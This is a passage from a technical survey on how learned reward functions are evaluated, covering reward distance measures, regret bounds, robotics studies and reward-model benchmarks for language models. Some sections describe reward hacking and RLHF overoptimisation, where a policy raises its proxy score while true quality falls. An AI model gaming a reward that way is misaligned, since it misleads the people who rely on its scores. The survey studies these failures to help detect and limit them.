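The distance works well for the four learned rewards. The two close ones produce nearly expert policies in both mazes, and the two distant ones fail in both. The policies that had trained alongside the adversarial rewards did reach the goal in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Those rewards were apparently adequate on the routes those policies took but not elsewhere, so someone who judged the rewards by those policies would have missed the problem.

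Mirage is the exception. It looks better than any of the learned rewards with random coverage and perfect with expert coverage, because neither policy goes near the false goal often enough to affect the correlation. But a policy trained on Mirage gets about the worst return in the table. Mixing the two coverage policies reveals the problem, because the expert actions lead around the wall and the random actions lead off the route.

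This result also shows an advantage of the rollout method, because training found the error in Mirage without anybody choosing where to look. Training pushes a policy towards the places where its reward is highest, so it easily finds a reward that is too high in one remote spot, which a random sample misses. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including a rollout, gives information only about the moves it visits. They recommend reporting EPIC alongside the performance of trained policies.

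Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.71, the same as for one of the adversarial rewards, while Mirage's distance stayed at zero.

A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole episodes, which is close to how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked recorded trajectories. But shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on where the episode starts. In the sliding task, where the starting position varies, Gleave and colleagues found that this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC correctly gave zero.

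### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs every state with every other state, including pairs that no single move connects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable for those impossible transitions. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room, so its training data contain nothing similar, and the learned reward for teleporting could be any number. EPIC includes these arbitrary rewards in its averages, so they affect the distance it computes.

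Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. The formula keeps the structure of EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state reachable from s in one action, and S″ is a state reachable from s′ in one action. Shaping still cancels, and the second step is the same Pearson distance. In the last term, a move from S′ to S″ may still be impossible, but the two states are near each other.

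Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a field of moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The table uses moves from a random policy. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Reward used for training | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
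| | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rates both learned rewards as nearly unrelated to the true one, even though policies trained on them do better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers fitted the learned rewards to a shaped version of the true reward, which is easier to learn from. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. Impossible moves seem to be the cause. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the Bouncing Balls regression model on randomly paired states, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014.

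DARD gets the order right in both tasks, and it worked about as well when the researchers replaced the exact model of the environment with a learned one. Its distances are still hard to translate into lost return. In Reacher, the distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064, while the return falls by more than half.

The method is also less general than EPIC, because it assumes that the environment will respond to actions in much the same way after deployment. It works badly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because small errors in the learned reward outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, the task where EPIC had done well.

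### Bounds in both directions

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution, the other change from the previous section that doesn't affect behaviour. For the shuttle that goes to A or C with equal probability, a reward of 10 for A and 0 for C is equivalent to a reward of 0 for A and 10 for C. But if the sample contains only these two outcomes, EPIC gives the distance between the two reward functions as 1, its maximum.

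Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that ignore both changes. The calculation begins with a canonical form that is the same for two rewards exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One version uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ·V(S′)]

Here the average is over the states S′ that the action can lead to, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over S′ gives the shuttle ride the same reward in both cases, and the V terms remove the shaping. The next step divides the canonical reward by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, so that scale doesn't matter. The last step measures an ordinary distance between the two rescaled rewards. This distance is zero if and only if the two original rewards rank all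 policies in the same order.

STARC also comes with a stronger guarantee than EPIC's. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned reward R₂. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with another, π₂, that is at least as good according to the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward is limited:

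J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂)

The term in brackets is the difference between the best and worst expected returns any policy can get, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. Because the inequality holds for any such pair of policies, it also covers training that stops before reaching the best policy. They also prove a lower bound: for any two rewards, some such replacement loses at least L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂), where L is another constant. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds differs from a STARC metric by at most constant factors.

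Learned reward 1 gets the larger distance because of its worst-case regret, even though it sends the robot to A. A policy that drives to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time is worth 8.4 to the user. Learned reward 1 values this policy at 6, the same as always driving to C, which is worth 0 to the user. Switching from the first policy to the second would look harmless during training but would lose 8.4 out of a possible 10. For learned reward 2, the worst switch of this kind loses 4.6. The distance reflects losses that could occur before training reaches the best policy, while ordinary regret measures only the loss once it does.

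### Why EPIC's bound is not enough

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no upper bound of this form. This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because their bound scales with the overall size of the rewards. STARC's bound scales with the range of returns that the choice of policy can affect, which can be tiny even when the rewards are enormous.

Suppose it is sunny half the time, and a person values a sunny day at 100 and a rainy one at 0. A robot serves the person either tea or coffee each day, and tea is worth 1 more than coffee. The learned reward has the right values for the weather but makes coffee worth 1 more than tea. If the sample gives equal weight to all four combinations of weather and drink, the EPIC distance is only 0.01, because the weather accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards. But the robot can choose only the drink, so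 it maximizes the learned reward by serving coffee every day, which is the worst it can do for the person.

EPIC's own bound still holds. K is 2 and the size of the true reward is about 71, so the bound allows a regret of about 23 even if only the current day counts. The actual regret is 1, which is the most the robot could have lost. If sunshine were worth 10,000, the distance would be 0.0001 and the robot would still serve coffee, so no constant U can work for EPIC. A STARC metric averages out the weather and gives the two rewards the maximum distance.

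Skalse and colleagues argue that people care about the relative loss, which seems right for a robot whose environment is known. But EPIC counts the weather because a robot that later books holidays could influence how much sun the person gets, and it would need to have learned how much the person values sunshine. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to apply to any environment with the same states and actions, and they point out that no distance can then give a lower bound on regret. In an environment where the agent's actions make no difference, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero.

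### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards. For each pair they calculated the distances and the regret, this time between best policies only. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the STARC metric that uses the same normalisation and final distance. Squaring these correlations shows that EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for about 73%. STARC does better, but it still leaves about 27% unexplained even when the environment and both rewards are known exactly.

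The choice of normalisation and distance matters as well as the canonical form. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's canonical form with a normalisation and distance based on the largest single value lowered its correlation to 0.052. STARC's canonical form did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and distance. The proofs guarantee only that some constants exist, so they don't show which combination is best in practice.

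In larger environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues tried a STARC metric on the Reacher environment, using a scale where identical rewards score 0 and opposite ones score 2. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose exact distance is 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, and the researchers consider that good enough for ranking. But someone who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell that the reward was equivalent to the true one.

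### Comparing rewards from sparse data

A related problem is that recorded data usually contain only a small share of the conceivable transitions between states. A 10×10 grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how missing transitions affect EPIC. They took one reward in an eight-state environment, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and calculated the canonical reward for the same transition each time. The results should all be identical, and they were when the sample included every transition. Their standard deviation was 2.8 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing.

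Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) computes averages over the moves the data actually contain, without assuming that every state leads to every other. On its own, that would leave some shaping behind, so the formula adds four more terms to cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γ·R(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²·R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ·R(S₂, A, S₆) + γ·R(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²·R(S₄, A, S₅)]

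S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the data, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. Some of the moves in the last two terms may be missing from the data, but the sets overlap enough that the data usually includes some of them. Under simplifying assumptions, Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that their method's worst-case relative error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

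The tests used 20×20 grids and compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than the other two measures. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form.

In another test they used the distances to identify which agent a reward had come from, by comparing it with rewards from known agents. The test covered seven settings, including a StarCraft II combat simulation and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With hand-specified rewards in StarCraft II, for example, SRRD identified 76.5% correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. Identifying an agent is a different task from predicting how much a user will lose,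 so this test is weaker evidence about regret than the experiments with trained policies.

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation it requires. Its canonical form uses the expected return from each state, and they think calculating this can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the calculation manageable because the policy stays fixed and can be random.

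### What happened when researchers used them

EPIC is still used despite its successors. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to check reward models built from vision-language models, which judge a robot's progress from images. Fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. The paper presents this as evidence that the reward itself improved, and not just the policies trained on it. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predictions of how far an agent has progressed towards a goal described in words. The reward there depends only on the state, so the canonical form is unnecessary and EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between predicted and true rewards.

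*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, looks at the results and revises the code. The paper measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward supplied with the task, for four such systems on ten robot-arm tasks and four movement tasks. The written rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones were. Their distance was about 0.2 to 0.3 on the arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on the movement tasks, compared with 0.74.

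However, closeness did not predict success. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks, although it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks. Revision didn't bring the rewards closer either. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 system-task pairs, and it rose in 10.

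This is consistent with EPIC's bound, which concerns the best policy for each reward. These systems train for a limited time, and a reward that differs from the reference may simply be easier to learn from. The sample also came from competent policies, the same narrow kind of coverage that made Mirage look perfect. The rewards being compared were all fairly close to the reference, so other influences on training could easily outweigh small differences in distance. Still, people choosing between reasonable candidates are in the same position, and the distance was almost no help here.

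### A reward to compare with

Like the simpler measures of reward recovery, all of these distances need the true reward or a trusted substitute. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for datasets that already contain true rewards.

When the true reward exists but is expensive to consult, Gleave and colleagues suggest paying that cost once. The creators of a benchmark would consult it a limited number of times, fit a proxy reward to the answers, and compare all later rewards with the proxy. This works because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

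distance(learned, true) ≤ distance(learned, proxy) + distance(proxy, true)

If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, then the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. Researchers can measure the distance between the proxy and the true reward when they have coded the true reward themselves, but not when it is a real person's. In that case, a small distance between the learned reward and the proxy shows only that those two agree.

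When there is no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distances between reward models that come from different methods or data, and looking for clusters. They consider a large cluster more likely to be correct because several methods have produced similar rewards. That is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but models trained on the same people's answers may all have learned the same errors from them.

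## Does a nearly correct reward give good behaviour?

If a study has a true reward and the learned reward is close to it, the regret bounds for EPIC and STARC suggest that behaviour should be good, but their constants are too loose to show how close the learned reward must be. Robotics researchers mostly use simpler measures. Wilde and Alonso-Mora reviewed these and sorted most of them into two families, weight similarity and true reward collected. They then tested whether a good score in either family means that the robot will do what the user wants.

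### Same similarity, different paths

In their example, a robot drives to a goal at constant speed and can choose how tightly it turns. The reward penalizes the path's length and its jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes and stands for discomfort or risk. The user gives each a weight of 0.5. Estimate A puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerk, and estimate B reverses these weights.

The cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights measures their similarity, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Both estimates have a cosine of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01.

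| | Weights (length, jerk) | Similarity | Reward, first goal | Regret, first goal | Reward, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

At the first goal, B is more than six times as bad for the user as A, but at the second, only B finds the user's favourite path. Weight similarity doesn't distinguish the two estimates, and choosing the one with lower regret at the first goal gives A, which does worse at the second.

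Behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the reward weights. For example, when a robot plans a route around an obstacle, many different weights lead to the same tight path around one side. Once the weight on path length passes some threshold, the planner switches to the other side. Two estimates can be equally far from the true weights but fall on different sides of the threshold, and so produce different routes.

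### Worst cases and typical cases

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove a worst-case theorem about each family. For weights, regret can be arbitrarily large at any similarity below 1. The other theorem concerns relative reward, which is the true reward collected as a share of the best available. Even if a robot does almost perfectly in training, there are test tasks on which its relative reward can fall to 0.

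To see how common such failures are, they simulated three robots. They drew 100 random lists of weights, picked some as users, and treated every list as an estimate of each user's weights. They repeated this 40 times, for 1,000 combinations of user and task. The table gives the mean Pearson correlations.

| Robot | Features | Weight similarity vs relative reward | Relative reward, training vs test |
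|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot near people | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Simulated car | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Arm serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Individual correlations also varied widely around the averages. For the car, the correlation between weight similarity and relative reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the user and task. Results carried over from training to test much better for the drinks robot, though even there the lowest correlation was −0.21.

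These numbers are weaker evidence against *nearly* correct rewards than they seem. The users were simulated and no learning took place, so the estimates were random lists of weights, most of them probably not close to the user's. A real learning method would produce estimates closer to the user's weights, and the correlation over all the random ones is little guide to how those would perform. Some of the low correlations are also harmless, because in some driving scenes nearly every list of weights gave close to the best result, which left little variation to predict.

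Other cases were harmful. For one user of the mobile robot, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 led to behaviour that earned less than a quarter of the relative reward, on a normalised scale. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that their planning problems are simple, which leaves open how serious the problem is for real robots.

### What changes when features are bounded

The theorem about weights sounds as if accuracy were worthless. But it depends on letting the features be as large as one likes. Suppose instead that every feature lies between −1 and 1, and that the errors in the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most ε. This sum is called the L1 distance. Switching between the true weights w and the learned weights w′ then changes the reward of any behaviour by at most ε. Let x be the best behaviour under the true weights, x′ the best under the learned weights, and φ the list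 of features. Then

w·φ(x) ≤ w′·φ(x) + ε

w′·φ(x) + ε ≤ w′·φ(x′) + ε

w′·φ(x′) + ε ≤ w·φ(x′) + 2ε

The middle line holds because x′ is the best behaviour under w′. Together, the lines show that the true reward of x′ is at most 2ε below that of x, so regret is at most 2ε. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) states the same bound for automated decision rules.

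In the path example, both estimates are at an L1 distance of 0.2 from the user's weights, so the bound would be 0.4. Estimate B loses 0.52, which can exceed the bound because the features are much larger than 1. The user's best path has a reward of −5.84 with weights of 0.5 on length and jerk, so these two features add up to 11.68.

A choice between two routes shows how regret grows without limit. One route has a length of 200 and a jerk of 100, and the other has a length of 100 and a jerk of 204. The user weights length and jerk at 0.5 each, which gives the routes penalties of 150 and 152. A robot that has learned weights of 0.51 and 0.49 calculates penalties of 151 and 150.96, so it takes the second route, for a regret of 2. If every length and jerk were 1,000 times larger, the robot would make the same choice and the regret would be 2,000, though the similarity between the learned weights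 and the user's would still be 0.9998.

The loss is also only about 1.3% of the cost in both cases, so some of the unboundedness comes only from the choice of units. The unboundedness is more serious when the learned weight on a feature such as jerk is zero and the true weight is slightly above zero. The robot will then accept any amount of jerk to make its path a little shorter, and the damage is bounded only if jerk itself is bounded.

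The bound is looser for long tasks. If the features are at most 1 at each step, their discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of ε = 0.01 in the weights allows a regret of up to 2 instead of 0.02.

Bounded features don't prevent the failure described by the theorem about training and test tasks. Each of the three destinations can be written as a feature that is 1 if the robot goes there and 0 otherwise, and learned reward 1 still has no regret while A is open but a relative reward of 0 once A closes. The 2ε bound, by contrast, holds in every environment with the same bounded features.

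A system can even get low regret while learning almost nothing about the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches somebody who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The only assumption about the person is that their average regret shrinks towards zero over time. In the simplest version, the system can treat the person's latest choice as the only option with any value, and its total regret will be at most slightly more than the person's own. But no method can guarantee that its error about the reward will shrink, because the person's choices may reveal little beyond which option is best.

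Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest measuring regret on several test tasks, perhaps chosen adversarially to find those where the robot does worst. Unlike random tasks, adversarial ones could give an upper limit on the regret in any task.

### Small average losses and large single ones

Flanigan and Si report both weight error and regret for the same simulated people. They study internal pluralism, the idea that one person can judge by several conflicting priorities. In the simulation, a decision rule chooses one of five candidates, as when a hospital allocates a kidney. Each candidate has five features with values between 0 and 1, and the person's weights on these features add up to 1. The system learns the weights from the person's answers about which of two candidates the rule should select.

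The system assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they did, the error in the weights was negligible. Flanigan and Si also simulated people who departed from the model whenever they were torn or indifferent but had to choose. Some tossed a coin, some went by their most important priority that favoured either candidate, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The L1 error rose to between 0.28 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 2. The regrets in the table are shares of the range between the best and the worst candidate, averaged over 40 random sets of true weights.

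| What undecided people do | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, badly wrong weights reduce the value of decisions very little. But the worst single decision can lose more than a third of what was at stake, which matters a great deal if the decision is about a kidney transplant.

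The weight error gives a useful bound on these worst cases. Because the features lie between 0 and 1, two candidates can differ by at most 1 on each, and the argument above gives a bound of ε instead of 2ε. The errors of 0.28 to 0.48 are therefore also upper bounds on the regret in a single decision. The actual worst cases were between 0.17 and 0.39, not far below these bounds, but the average regret was much lower.

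Flanigan and Si also found that the cosine similarity of the weights closely tracked average regret, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora found it a poor guide. This is probably because Flanigan and Si averaged over 300 random decisions, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora looked at one planning task at a time. The jumps in behaviour largely even out over many varied decisions, but a user with only one kitchen doesn't benefit from that averaging.

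Letting simulated people say that they couldn't decide reduced both regret and weight error. In one setting, average regret after 25 questions was 0.03% with this option, compared with 1.2% when people had to choose and did so exactly as the model assumed. After 100 questions, the weight error was 0.014 with the option and 0.16 without it. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

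### When the error is small only on average

When a learned reward has no weights to compare, developers can usually measure its average error on data they have collected, but a small average can hide a large error on a rare outcome. Suppose 99% of a robot's recorded trips went to A and 1% to B. The true values of A and B are 10 and 6, and the learned values are 10 and 10.1. The mean squared error is only 0.01·4.1², or about 0.17, but the robot will always drive to B, and the user loses 4 on every trip.

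Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe this problem with a coverage coefficient C. For a given policy, one takes the action it would choose in each situation, divides 1 by that action's share of the data for the situation, and averages the results. For a policy that always drives to B, C is 1/0.01, or 100. An error of size δ about an action with a share of 1/C adds only δ²/C to the mean squared error ε. If there are no other errors, then

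δ = √(C·ε)

With the numbers above, √(100·0.168) gives back the error of 4.1.

Better learning methods cannot always avoid this loss. Lee and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on how well even the best method can do in its worst case. Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any reward function available to the model could reach, and C is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient of any policy. For every method there is a true reward for which the expected regret is at least

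(1/48)·(√(C·ε) + a term that shrinks with more data)

The proof uses situations with two actions, one of which makes up only 1/C of the data. In many of them, the rare action is a little better or a little worse than the common one, but every reward function available to the model gives both actions the same reward. There are so many of these situations that the data contain too few examples of each, so any method often has to guess which action is better.

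The number of situations in the proof can grow with the amount of data, so the result doesn't mean that one fixed task stays unlearnable however much data there is. The guaranteed loss is also small, about 0.04 with rewards between 0 and 10, a C of 100 and an ε of 0.03. The result is more useful for showing how the loss scales. Halving the √(C·ε) term requires cutting the mean squared error to a quarter or making the rare action four times as common in the data.

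Lee and colleagues analyse a cautious method that can help. It subtracts a penalty for poor coverage from each policy's estimated value. The penalty is √(C − 1) times a limit on the typical error, and that limit is about 0.41 in the example. This lowers B from 10.1 to about 6.0 and A from 10 to 9.96, so the robot goes to A. The method's regret depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not alternatives with high estimated values. But setting the penalty requires knowing roughly how wrong the learned reward is.

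A reward function with a smaller average error can even lead to worse choices. Lee and colleagues construct a case that fits the robot serving tea or coffee. Tea is again worth 1 more than coffee, but a sunny day now adds 6 to the value of either. In the data, the robot served coffee on 75% of sunny days and tea on 75% of rainy ones, and its reward model can't take the weather into account. The average values are 2.5 for tea and 4.5 for coffee. A reward function with these values has a mean squared error of 6.75, and one with 1 for tea and 0 for coffee has an error of 18. The robot serves the wrong drink every day if it uses the more accurate function, and the right drink if it uses the other. Comparing the two drinks on the same day removes the effect of the weather and avoids the mistake.

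### Rewards that fail the second time

The bounds so far assume that the robot finds the best behaviour for the learned reward, but the same reward can work in one training run and fail in the next.

When researchers train a reward and a policy together, they usually report how well that policy does. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, also froze the finished reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. They simulated the comparisons, so they could calculate the true return of both policies.

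One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. With more training, the original policy earned higher returns but new policies earned lower ones, so choosing rewards by the original policy's returns alone would have meant choosing those that worked worst for new policies.

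McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the reward model's training data. A well-trained policy produces mostly clips of good running, so the data contains few examples of the transition from bad running to good. A new policy starts out running badly, so the reward model guides it poorly at first. This is a hypothesis, and they did not find a significant effect of the same kind in a smaller task.

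The smaller task shows another way a reward can fail. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy rarely leaves that room, so the comparisons include little about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gives places there very high values by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, these accidental values were lower, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly changed the original policy's performance.

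If people need only the original policy, they can keep it and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned a policy, not a reward. The distinction matters to anyone who later wants to train a different system on the same reward.

Relearning doesn't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses feedback to correct an existing reward function. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards performed close to the best possible. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than during the correction, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps.

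### Rewards that suit one algorithm

The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the length of training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this with hand-written rewards in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score is the number of time steps the agent spends not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

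They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score their agents collected during training. The rankings hardly agreed when a training setting changed. The rank correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged a true score of about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

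A change of discount factor can change which policy is best, so that difference isn't surprising. The comparison between algorithms is more striking. All 107 of the expert-written reward functions it used made the right policy the best one in the easier layouts of the grid, but the rank correlations across six pairs of algorithms were only between −0.08 and 0.25. One function's average score was about 139,000 with DDQN and about 15,000 with A2C. The scores accumulate over all of training, so they measure how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it ends up behaving.

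The experts came from a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had an hour to produce the best agent they could. Only 47% submitted a reward function under which the right policy was optimal when food and water were in opposite corners. A common mistake was to rate each situation on its own, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

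Booth and colleagues also retested the rewards that participants had tried before submitting one. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

These rewards were written by hand for one small task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to learned rewards. But the same risk arises when a benchmark uses a single algorithm to train a policy on each method's reward. Part of the ranking may reflect which rewards suit that algorithm. Repeating the training with a second algorithm would help show how much.

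## Does an accurate reward model produce a better language model?

Nobody has coded the true reward for answers to arbitrary questions, so developers of language models can't calculate regret or any of the reward distances. They usually measure ranking accuracy instead. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers keep some of these comparisons out of the reward model's training. Accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, and random guessing would average 50%.

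*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A further set has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. The best reward model in the paper's ranking scored 84.1 out of 100.

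A developer who picks a high-scoring reward model hopes it will produce a better language model. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the relationship between the reward model's score and the language model's quality "remains poorly understood". The evidence so far suggests that it depends a lot on how the developer uses the reward model.

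### Selecting answers and training on them

In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. RLHF repeatedly updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, often using proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

RLHF can amplify a reward model's errors more than best-of-n can. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, because the answer has to appear among the n drafts. If the language model writes some strange answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million. RLHF has no such limit. If the reward model overrates the strange answer, enough training can make it the usual one, and the policy gets worse while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law,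 the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. To limit this, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the mildest form of the problem, in which the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, with variances σᵣ² and σ², the share of an above-average score that is real is

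σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

When the noise in a reward model's scores varies as much as the true reward, the model's accuracy is 75%, and choosing high-scoring answers raises the true reward by half as much as the scores suggest. If all errors were like this noise, developers could use accuracy to calculate exactly how much of a gain in score was real.

Not all real errors are independent noise of this kind. When Wen and colleagues selected more strongly with best-of-n, the true reward hardly fell in one set of tests, but in another it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model, even at similar levels of accuracy. Independent noise can't cause such a fall.

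### Ten reward models with flipped labels

To calculate regret, Wen and colleagues used reward models as stand-ins for people. They trained ten on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

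(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the expected true reward, π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy optimised for the imperfect copy, and π* is the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means π has the same expected true reward as π*, and a negative value means π is worse than π₀.

Higher reward model accuracy went with lower regret. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO run without the penalty for moving away from the original model. But policies could differ a lot even when their reward models were about equally accurate.

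The choice of test answers also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n on pairs of middling and poor answers, and for PPO on pairs of very good and middling answers, probably because PPO training moves the policy towards answers near the top. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

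These correlations probably overstate how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting language model. The ten reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same examples, so they differed mainly in how many random errors they had picked up. Reward models from different developers also differ in the kinds of error they make.

### Where the benchmark stops predicting

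Malik and colleagues tested a much more varied collection of 113 reward models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks with one language model, then used each reward model to select among them. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers selected. RewardBench 2 is therefore a good guide for developers choosing a reward model for best-of-n.

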